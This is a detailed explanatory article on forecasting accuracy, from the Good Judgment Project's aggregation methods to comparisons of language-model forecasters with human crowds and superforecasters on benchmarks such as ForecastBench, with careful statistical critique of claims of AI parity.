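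The project's combined forecasts were the best in the tournament in each of the first two years. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 30% ahead of the intelligence community's own. That figure comes from the winners' university. Because it compares two combined forecasts, some of the 30% may reflect a better way of combining forecasts rather than better forecasters.

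### How much of the improvement was less noise

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, so it helps to know what kind of error training and teamwork had already removed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the project's gains in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise.

They illustrate information, bias and noise with a forecaster who has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who knows only that the coin is fair should say 25%. Ben sees the first toss and says 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails, so his forecasts vary because he has information. Chloe sees nothing and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so she always says 36%, which is bias. Ana sees a toss of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss. She says 50% or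 0% just as often as Ben does, but the variation in her forecasts is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

Nobody could tell Ana from Ben on a single question, but over many questions Ben's forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes and Ana's don't. The statistical model uses this difference to estimate how much noise a group has. Satopää and colleagues applied it to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, with 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions per comparison. The table shows the estimated fall in the Brier score and how much each source contributed.

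| Comparison | Fall in Brier score | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 7% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Training, people in teams | 12% | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Teams instead of working alone, untrained | 14% | 59% | 26% | 14% |
| Teams instead of working alone, trained | 18% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 33% | 51% | 30% | 19% |

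The project designed its training course to correct biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but the course barely changed the measured bias and worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to turn vague hunches like "very likely" into numbers more consistently. In the last row, better information accounts for only about a fifth of superforecasters' advantage over trained teams, and less noisy judgement for about half. This differs from the popular picture of superforecasters as people who spot clues that everyone else has missed.

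In this analysis, bias means forecasting change too often or too rarely. Only about 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, and every group except the superforecasters overestimated the chance of change.

The split is an estimate from a model that doesn't fit perfectly. In one comparison, the percentages for untrained people working alone imply a predicted Brier score of about 0.25, but the actual score was 0.19. More importantly, noise in this model includes any variation unrelated to the outcome, even variation that forecasters share, as when several of them take the same irrelevant news story seriously. The finding that noise causes about half of people's avoidable error therefore doesn't mean that averaging would remove half of it, because averaging removes only the noise that forecasters don't share.

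### From a simple average to the winning forecast

The simplest way to combine a crowd's forecasts is to average them, giving everyone equal weight. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) used such an average of people working alone as its control and tested three changes to it on more than 2,000 forecasters.

The project began by giving old forecasts less weight, because people are slow to revise and on any given day many of a crowd's forecasts are weeks out of date. Using only the current day's forecasts would have left too few. Each forecast's weight shrank exponentially with age, and a time constant of a couple of days usually worked best.

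They also gave more weight to people who seemed likely to forecast well. In the first year, these were people who scored high on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and numeracy. Later versions used people's track records and how often they revised their forecasts.

Finally, they extremized the weighted average, with a factor of 3 to 4. Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging worked much less well.

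An invented example shows how far each step can move a forecast. Ana says 80% today, Ben said 70% two days ago, and Chloe said 30% twenty days ago. The simple average is 60%. With a time constant of two days, Ben's forecast gets 37% as much weight as Ana's, and Chloe's gets almost none, so the average rises to 77%. If Ben's good record doubles his weight, the average falls to 76%. Extremizing by a factor of 3 then raises it to 97%. The squared error of this final forecast is 0.001 if the event happens and 0.94 if it doesn't, compared with 0.16 and 0.36 for the simple average.

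The real gains followed a similar pattern. Ungar and colleagues found that extremizing helped most and weighting by test scores helped least. They were pleased that test scores added so little, because few organisers have them. Taking the median came a close second to extremizing the mean, and it needs no tuning.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) measured some of these effects with data from all four years. For untrained people working alone, whose individual Brier scores averaged roughly 0.2, simple averaging lowered the score by 0.07 by reducing noise. It also raised the score by about 0.02, mainly by pulling forecasts towards 50%, so the net improvement was 0.05. Averaging on a scale similar to log-odds avoided most of that increase.

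They then added the project's refinements one at a time and in combination. Favouring recent forecasts and favouring good forecasters each reduced noise further, by about the same amount. A final recalibration step, which can extremize the average and also shift it up or down, accounted for almost all of the reduction in bias and almost all of the gain from combining information scattered across the crowd. Recalibration alone did about as well as all three refinements together. For superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew, simple averaging worked about as well as more elaborate methods, except when an event was close.

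Extremizing worked partly because of the questions asked. When four in five events don't happen and forecasters overestimate the chance of change, moving low forecasts further from 50% also moves them closer to the truth. Satopää and colleagues found that this kind of correction reduced bias, especially for events still far off. A factor of 3 or 4 suited this tournament, but it might make forecasts worse on questions where change is common or where the crowd underestimates it.

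### Polls against prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability estimate. Many economists expected markets to beat any survey, because people who know something can profit by trading on it. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested this at the Good Judgment Project by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports the results for 261 events over two seasons.

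Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' stated probabilities beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters and recalibrated. The advantage was biggest early in long questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The superforecasters took no part in this comparison, so they can't explain the teams' advantage.

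Whether the same people's forecasts beat the market depended on how the researchers combined them. A market does part of the combining automatically, because good traders gain money and therefore influence, while a survey needs someone to keep records and fit a formula. Atanasov acknowledges that a market with real money and thousands of traders, rather than hundreds, might have changed the result.

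Neither market prices nor stated probabilities captured everything the crowd knew. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining the two was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. People evidently knew things that the prices did not fully reflect.

### Whether forecasters should work alone

Accounts of the wisdom of crowds often recommend that people make their estimates without seeing anyone else's, so that they don't all make the same mistake. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* connects this worry with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which left the impression that people conform too readily for groups to judge well. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) gave more direct evidence in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. When people in their experiment saw others' estimates, their own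 became less diverse.

The Good Judgment teams did best in the first year, although on this view they should have done badly. Team members were more accurate than people who saw only the spread of others' forecasts, who were in turn more accurate than people working alone. Mellers and colleagues concluded that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists".

Individual scores don't quite establish that sharing forecasts helps the crowd, because someone who can see the crowd's forecasts can copy the average and become more accurate without adding anything to it. Testing this requires comparing the combined forecasts. Ungar and colleagues did so and found that the combined forecasts of teams had much lower error than those of people working alone. Letting people see the crowd's forecasts without discussion also helped, though less.

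Both sets of results fit the ambiguity decomposition, in which the crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. Discussion tends to reduce both the average error and the spread, so the crowd improves only if the average error falls by more. That can happen when members learn something, but if they merely copy one another, the spread can fall by more and the crowd gets worse. In the Good Judgment teams, the gain from learning evidently exceeded the loss of spread. The 2022 study of aggregators also found that loss: in crowds of ten, averaging had less noise to remove when more of the members had worked together on a team.

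The teams had several advantages over people who simply see each other's estimates. Members exchanged news articles and reasons, the project had taught them to criticise each other's arguments constructively, and questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, during which new evidence could appear. Members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2). The crowd was also divided into separate teams. With an average of 177 people in each experimental condition and at most 25 on a team, a condition would have had about seven teams or more, and a mistake that spread through one need not have reached the others. The experiment didn't test how much this separation helped, but it is a sensible way to get some of the benefits of discussion while keeping some independence.

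### How few forecasters are enough

The project had thousands of volunteers, but when Satopää and colleagues drew random crowds of different sizes from the untrained forecasters, going from five people to 75 improved the average forecast only a little.

Diebold and colleagues found the same pattern among economists in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging helps more with their inflation forecasts than with their growth forecasts, whose errors are more strongly correlated, but the gains level off equally early for both. At a correlation of 0.6, roughly the figure for inflation, averaging five forecasts cuts the squared error by 32% and averaging fifteen cuts it by 37%. The reduction can't exceed 40%, however many forecasts are averaged.

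Some of the remaining error is shared among forecasters. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) uses the same survey to test the common explanation of why crowds are accurate, which is that individual judgements scatter evenly around the truth, so their errors cancel. The data contradict this explanation, because the economists' forecasts tend to cluster on one side of the outcome, and adding more economists doesn't correct this.

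If a handful of forecasters gives most of the benefit, it makes sense to choose them well. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), two years before they published *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* on the same idea. They ranked people by past accuracy and averaged only the top few. They used about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as distances, prices and temperatures from laboratory experiments, and about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators from the Philadelphia survey between 1969 and 2009. Averaging the top three to six people worked as well as averaging everyone, and often better. It also consistently beat relying on the person with the best record.

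The economist Sung Won Sohn's record shows why it is risky to rely on a single top forecaster. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named him the most accurate of its panel of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months he ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. Such a short record reflects luck more than skill, but it may still be good enough to separate the better half of a panel from the worse half. To form a small crowd, the organiser only needs to find several of the better forecasters, and their remaining errors can partly cancel.

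Many people underestimate the benefit of averaging forecasts. Mannes and colleagues described to 96 adults a committee of five whose forecasts of cinema attendance missed by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked how far the average of all five forecasts would miss. Two thirds of them said 30, which is correct only if all five forecasters always err in the same direction. Whenever some guess too high and others too low, the average misses by less.

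### Track records, effort and updating

To select good forecasters or give them extra weight, an organiser first has to identify them. Atanasov found that people who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who made modest claims. Past scores are a better guide, and about twenty settled questions were enough for a useful track record. Without such a record, tests can help a little. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants and found that accuracy was correlated with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

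The best forecasters also worked much harder. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. In the second year they answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61 for ordinary team members. Accurate forecasters usually revised often and in small steps. Failing to update hurt accuracy, particularly for people who had started out certain. Outcomes given a 100% chance early in a question's life happened only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those given 100% near the end. Forecasters never went back to update many of the early forecasts.

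Training and teamwork still improved accuracy after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how early people forecast and how often they updated, so frequent revision doesn't explain all of the improvement. The constant scoring probably helped too. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who are well calibrated, get clear and repeated feedback on their predictions, as the tournament's volunteers did.

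Even so, crowds can do badly on some questions. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate of such clashes over a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved Yes. The trained teams' average Brier score was 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The teams had followed a good method, but nearly all of them forecast too low, so averaging their forecasts could do little to help.

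## The first direct test: twelve language models against 925 people

When language models first competed against human forecasting crowds, they did badly. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 performed in a three-month Metaculus tournament that began in July 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the human median's was 0.07. GPT-4 did not do significantly better than always answering 50%, even though its prompt for some questions included the human median.

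Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, got closer to the accuracy of human crowds by giving models the news. They used 914 questions from five forecasting sites, on which the crowds scored 0.149. Without news, most of their 14 models did no better than random guessing, and the best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. Their full system searched for articles, discarded irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. It then collected three forecasts from GPT-4 and three from a copy trained on reasoning that had beaten the crowd on earlier questions, and averaged the six after trimming the extremes. It scored 0.179, which closed about half the gap between the best model without news and the crowds. The system scored 0.186 without the special training and 0.206 without either the training or the news, so most of the gain came from the news.

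The system beat the crowd in some conditions, but neither forecast well in them. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, for example, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240.

Halawi and colleagues also reported a trimmed mean for the models without news, which scored 0.208, the same as the best single model. When the prompt asked for reasons first, the trimmed mean scored 0.224, worse than the best model's 0.209. On this evidence, averaging models without news was no better than picking the best one, and both were far behind the human crowd.

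These tests used questions about past events, which can give away their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If that question appears in a set already settled by 2024, the answer must be Yes, because a No could not be known until 2036. The paper found this flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions. The flaw would tend to raise the models' scores, so it can't explain why they lost.

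### The contest

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the answers. They suspected that single models had lost partly because each was one forecaster against a crowd, so they assembled a crowd of twelve models. The test used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, in which 925 people made at least one forecast.

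The models came from companies in six countries and ranged from 7 billion parameters to an estimated 1.6 trillion. Three of them could search the internet. At most nine of the twelve were distinct models, because GPT-4 appeared both with and without search, Google's PaLM 2 appeared both by itself and inside the chatbot Bard, and Solar was a variant of Meta's Llama 2, which was also in the group.

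Within 48 hours of each question opening, the researchers gave every model the same prompt three times. In it, they told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to consider base rates and reasons for and against before giving a probability. Some models crashed or refused to answer, so they obtained 1,007 of a possible 1,116 forecasts. The ensemble's forecast for each question was the median of the models' forecasts. The researchers compared it with the human median that Metaculus showed at the end of the day they queried the models, or at the end of the question's second day if they had queried them on its first.

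The questions included whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza, whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 and whether NASA would regain contact with Voyager 1, all before 2024. The only question about an AI company was whether OpenAI would report that its services had been online at least 99% of the time in December, so the contest didn't test whether models can forecast AI progress.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
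|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 with Bing search | 0.16 |
| Bard (PaLM 2 with search) | 0.19 |
| Human crowd (median) | 0.19 |
| LLM ensemble (median) | 0.20 |
| Falcon-180B, Claude 2 | 0.21 |
| Solar-0-70B | 0.22 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70B | 0.25 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| Coral | 0.38 |

Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered three tests. The ensemble was significantly more accurate than always forecasting 50% (p = 0.026, or 0.039 after correcting for multiple tests). Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the human crowd's (p = 0.85). Accuracy differed among the individual models, but every significant difference between a pair involved Coral, a model from Cohere.

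### What 31 questions can establish

The test behind the p-value of 0.85 could only have detected a very large difference. The ensemble's scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.12, and the human crowd's had one of 0.19. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2 + 0.19^2}{31}} \approx 0.04.$$

At the usual 5% significance level, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.11, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The human crowd scored 0.19, so the ensemble would have had to score around 0.30, much worse than always saying 50%, for the test to be likely to show that it was behind. Detecting a gap of 0.03, the size Halawi and colleagues found, would take about 440 questions on the same assumptions.

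Schoenegger and colleagues treated the two crowds' scores as separate samples. Because both crowds answered the same questions, a better test would have compared them question by question. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, this paired test could have detected a gap of about 0.08, which is still large. The questions were also not fully independent. Six concerned Israel, Gaza or Hamas, and two more concerned the Red Sea, so one development in the war could affect several answers.

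By a similar rough calculation, the human crowd's lead over always saying 50% was only about 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Because the test cannot establish that the crowd beats 50%, it is weak evidence that the language models match the crowd.

Simulations suggest the same. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, even 100 questions are often too few to distinguish a perfect forecaster from a noisy one. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulated 50-question tournament in which the noisy forecaster beats the perfect one 24% of the time.

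Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a test of whether the crowds were equally accurate, which they had not registered in advance. They tested whether the difference was smaller than 0.081, or half a standard deviation, in either direction. After they corrected a coding error, the result was significant at both ends of this range (p = 0.017 and 0.040). They acknowledge that the margin is wide.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* shows how wide the equivalence margin is. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems and declares a conflict of interest, but its arithmetic is right. With a margin of 0.081, the human crowd, which scored 0.19, counts as equivalent to someone who always says 50%. A forecaster who knew every answer in advance would count as equivalent to one who gave 72% to everything that happened and 28% to everything that didn't. Superforecasters on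 Good Judgment's public site would also count as equivalent to the site's participants as a whole, though FutureSearch puts the superforecasters' combined score at 0.146 and that of all participants at 0.195.

In the study's favor, someone who always said 50% would probably have failed the equivalence test on these 31 questions, because the range of uncertainty would have extended past the margin. But with enough questions, that person would have passed.

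### How much averaging helped

The twelve models' scores averaged 0.23, while their median forecast scored 0.20, better than nine of the twelve. Coral's very bad forecasts hardly affected the median.

But GPT-4 scored 0.15 by itself, so using it alone would have worked better on these questions than combining all twelve models. A forecaster could have chosen it in advance, because it was already regarded as one of the strongest models available. The ensemble beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 2.35 standard errors, while GPT-4 beat it by about five. GPT-4 did so without a crowd's advantages, although the original idea was that single models had failed to beat 50% because they lacked those advantages.

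In an early version of the paper, Schoenegger and colleagues described a "capabilities jump" from single models to crowds of models. In the published version, they write more cautiously that they could not show that the ensemble was better than its members. The gap between GPT-4 and the ensemble isn't significant.

The near-tie may owe more to the human crowd forecasting worse than in the previous tournament than to averaging the models. In that tournament, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and lost heavily to a human crowd that scored 0.07. This time the ensemble also scored 0.20, but the human crowd scored 0.19. The questions were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4 improved from 0.20 to 0.15, so there is no sign that the new questions were harder for machines.

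### The lean towards "yes"

The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions, or 45%, resolved Yes. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked. Like people, the models also tended to give round numbers. They made 38 forecasts of exactly 50% and none of 49% or 51%.

The evidence for a lean toward Yes is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a t-statistic of 86 for the difference between the average forecast and 50%, but that figure fits a comparison with zero. The correct figure is about 11, and even that is too high because the calculation treats 1,007 forecasts of 31 events as independent. Comparing the forecasts with what happened is more useful. They implied about 18 Yes outcomes and there were 14, a shortfall that could be due to chance.

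If the lean is real, it is a bias the models share. A constant error of 12 points would add about 0.015 to the Brier score of each model and of the ensemble. In the early version, Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that taking the median had counteracted the lean. A median can't counteract a lean that most of the forecasts share, and the published paper omits the suggestion.

Schoenegger and colleagues also measured calibration by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the squared gaps between the average forecast in each bin and the share of events that happened, so a perfect score is zero. The ensemble scored 0.041, better than every model except Falcon-180B, which scored 0.027. GPT-4, the most accurate model, scored 0.075. The researchers conclude that the ensemble was overconfident and most of the models were poorly calibrated. But 31 questions are too few to be sure, because with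 so few forecasts spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score roughly 0.05 by chance.

### Showing the models the human forecast

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the same 31 questions, this time asking for a range of probabilities. They then gave each model the human median and let it revise its forecasts. Both models improved. GPT-4's score, calculated from the midpoint of its range, fell from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's fell from 0.22 to 0.15. The researchers reported gains of 17% to 28%.

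The models generally revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the human median, which is sensible. But they weighted the human median less well than a fixed rule did. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median scored 0.12, significantly better than the models' own revisions.

The 17% to 28% improvement measures how much people's forecasts helped the models. To show that the models also improved on people's forecasts, the average of the two would have to be more accurate than the human median alone, and the second study doesn't show whether it was. Its human medians were taken when each question had been open longer, after people had been able to see the crowd's forecast and update their own, so they were probably more accurate than those in the first study.

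Halawi and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with the human crowd's, giving the crowd four times as much weight. This improved on the crowd's own score, from 0.149 to 0.146. The gain is small, but it suggests that the system did not just repeat the crowd's errors.

### Which people the models matched

The human crowd consisted of people who chose to enter a public tournament, not a team of superforecasters, and the study provides no evidence that the models could match such a team. Metaculus users also aren't typical of the public, since they sign up to forecast and compete for prizes.

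The 925 people each made at least one forecast during the tournament, but they did not all answer every question. In the previous tournament 843 people took part, but a typical question had forecasts from only 37 when Schoenegger and Park recorded the human median. A similar number here would matter little, because at an error correlation of 0.2 a crowd of 37 is equivalent to about 4.5 independent forecasters, nearly as many as a crowd of 925.

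The timing probably matters more. The researchers recorded the human median within about two days of a question opening, which was fair to the models but gave people little chance to follow events and revise their forecasts. For 15 of the questions, people could not yet see the crowd's forecast. Halawi and colleagues sampled forecasts on up to five dates while each question was open, and the crowd scored 0.104 on their 275 Metaculus questions. The questions were different, but the gap between 0.104 and 0.19 is large enough to suggest that the ensemble was compared with a human crowd well below its best.

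Newer models have since superseded all twelve in the ensemble. In Lu's tests on Metaculus questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 when given news summaries, but still did worse than a group of expert forecasters.

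## Language-model systems against skilled people in live benchmarks

The twelve models were compared with a public crowd on 31 questions. Two ongoing benchmarks use far more questions, all about future events, and compare AI systems with people chosen for their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has scored models on thousands of questions but has collected superforecasters' answers only once, in July 2024. Metaculus's FutureEval gives professionals and bots the same questions at the same time, but only about 100 per round. By the summer of 2026, neither benchmark showed a significant difference between the best AI systems and the human forecasters.

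### What ForecastBench asks

Half of the questions on ForecastBench are "dataset questions", which software writes by filling in a template with figures from public records, such as share prices, counts of protests and Wikipedia tables. Two questions in the September 2025 set were whether the Philippines would see more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December, and whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley record a month later. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from the betting and forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

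A new set of 500 questions comes out every two weeks. Each market question needs one forecast, while a dataset question needs up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years away.

In the first round of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions put to the models. The superforecasters' median forecast comfortably beat the best model (p < 0.001). Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the public's median forecast, even when the researchers gave them news articles and, on market questions, the human crowd's current forecast.

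### Comparing people and models that answered different questions

The superforecasters' questions from July 2024 do not overlap with those that recent models answered. If the newer questions are easier, comparing raw Brier scores would overstate the models' relative accuracy. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question.

For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. With $p$ for the forecast, $m$ for the price and $o$ for the outcome,

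$$\text{adjusted error} = (p-o)^2 - (m-o)^2.$$

A negative adjusted error means the forecaster did better than the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores from the institute's published data and code. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On these, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted error was −0.0173. To return to a familiar scale, the institute adds the market's average error over all the questions in the pool, which was then 0.0769, giving 0.0596.

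This method assumes that market prices were about as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If markets have improved, beating them by a given margin is harder now, and the comparison is unfair to the newer systems.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically. It treats every score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. If a model answered questions in two different rounds and did worse in the later one, the institute attributes the drop to harder questions. It can then compare the superforecasters with a system that arrived two years later through a chain of models that took part in overlapping rounds. A model may also do worse because its knowledge is out of date, which would make the later questions look harder than they are, so the institute leaves out models more than a year past their training cutoff when it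 estimates difficulty.

The overall score is the average for the two types of question. Since March 2026 the institute has reported it as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100.$$

On the index, always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters' score of 0.0596 on market questions converts to 75.6. The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 in April 2026, but the published index fell as the average difficulty of the question pool rose by 37%. Leaderboard figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

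### How the gap closed

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute had just opened the leaderboard to outside teams, which could use search tools, special training and ensembles. A few months later, entries from xAI and Cassi shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how the two entries worked. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 a question and some search tools, collected eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi's system first broke the question into smaller ones and wrote search queries for them. It filtered the results for relevance and age, collected forecasts from o3 and GPT-5, and had another language model examine the reasoning and settle on a final probability. On market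 questions, a language model also reviewed any forecast that differed a lot from the market price, and could change it.

Cassi's elaborate ensemble and repeated runs of one strong model did equally well on the leaderboard. But they used different underlying models, and nobody ran both methods on the same one.

In March 2026 the superforecasters still led by 0.086 to 0.103. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to catch up in March or May 2027, depending on which scale it used. In July it announced that models had probably caught up already. Cassi's newest system led the AI entries, with a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy with the superforecasters. The p-values for two xAI entries and one from Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The superforecasters still topped the institute's table, which de Neufville reproduces, so "parity" meant that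 their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier projections used a stricter condition, that the trend line reach the superforecasters' score.

Cassi's system was the first entry under a company's name to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and one anonymous entry also ranked above them. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 entries above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

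The institute also promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026. It had published no results by early December, so the human forecasts in the comparison still date from July 2024.

### Leaning on market prices

The institute includes a recent market price with each market question, usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Several models submitted forecasts at or near this price. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

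Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a forecaster who copied every market price in the prompt would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The institute's own test models, which had no access to news, typically scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 for copying it, so on average their changes to the price made the forecasts worse.

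Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both apparently improved on the price. Their adjusted errors were −0.022 and −0.017, each with a margin of error of about 0.017. Cassi's lead is much smaller than that margin.

Good Judgment, a main critic of the benchmark, sells forecasts by superforecasters. Its reply to the parity announcement complained that the models copied market prices. They did, but the superforecasters also had the prices on all 90 of their market questions, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Showing the price doesn't obviously give the models an advantage over the superforecasters. It does mean that on half of the benchmark, both sides started with a human crowd's forecast and tried to improve it.

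Anyone hoping to replace human crowds needs to know how well the systems forecast without market prices, since an AI milestone that is years away may have no busy market to consult. Cassi's review of market prices improved its score by nearly 0.01. Without it, the gap of 0.017 in early 2026 would have been almost 0.027. The review applies only to market questions, which make up half of the overall score, so its effect on those questions was presumably about twice as large.

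Market prices are also hard to keep out of a test. Bastani and colleagues note that a capable system with web access can find relevant markets without being told to. This seems to have happened in a *Financial Times* experiment on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system did as well as the market, and it wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better, including in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But the test covered few outcomes, because it began with the November 2024 meeting and the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year. If a cut happens, having forecast 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.006.

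### Is the human benchmark too weak?

Good Judgment's larger complaint is that the human forecasts come from people who worked mostly alone in 2024. A note in the firm's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives an average of about eight forecasters per question. A basic project for one of its clients uses at least sixteen forecasters, who can revise their forecasts, and critics who challenge them.

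The number of people probably matters least. At an error correlation of 0.2, going from eight forecasters to sixteen is equivalent to going from 3.3 independent forecasters to 4.0. The lack of discussion is more serious. Teams in the Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments did much better than people working alone, so ForecastBench has never tested models against superforecasters at their best.

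The human forecasts also date from July 2024. This did not put the forecasters at a disadvantage for lacking later news, because their questions began then too, but it makes the comparison depend entirely on the difficulty adjustment. The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received market questions on which beating the price was unusually easy or hard, and correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006. These checks make a large distortion less likely, but a simulation cannot rule one out, and a difference of 0.01 would be enough to change the ranking.

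### Many entries, one winner

By August 2026 Dominus could test 527 AI and human entries against the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because companies often submit several versions of a system, and with so many entries the one in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

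Without that correction, Cassi's best system beat the price (p = 0.004), and so did the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who have only ever had one entry, but not for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped a leaderboard built from many of the same outcomes. There were 90 entries that Dominus could not show to be worse than the price. If none of them had any real advantage over it, and their results were independent, at least one would reach a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time.

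Early leads on the preliminary leaderboard can disappear quickly. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April three had fallen below them as more questions resolved. The 17 entries above the superforecasters in July are harder to dismiss, though some of those have probably fallen below them too. The institute makes systems wait 50 days before joining the main leaderboard, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

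### Do the questions suit machines?

Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a long series of figures and calculating how often it rises or falls. A language model can do this in full for hundreds of questions, while a person with 200 questions to answer will take shortcuts. The question templates are also public now, so developers can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024.

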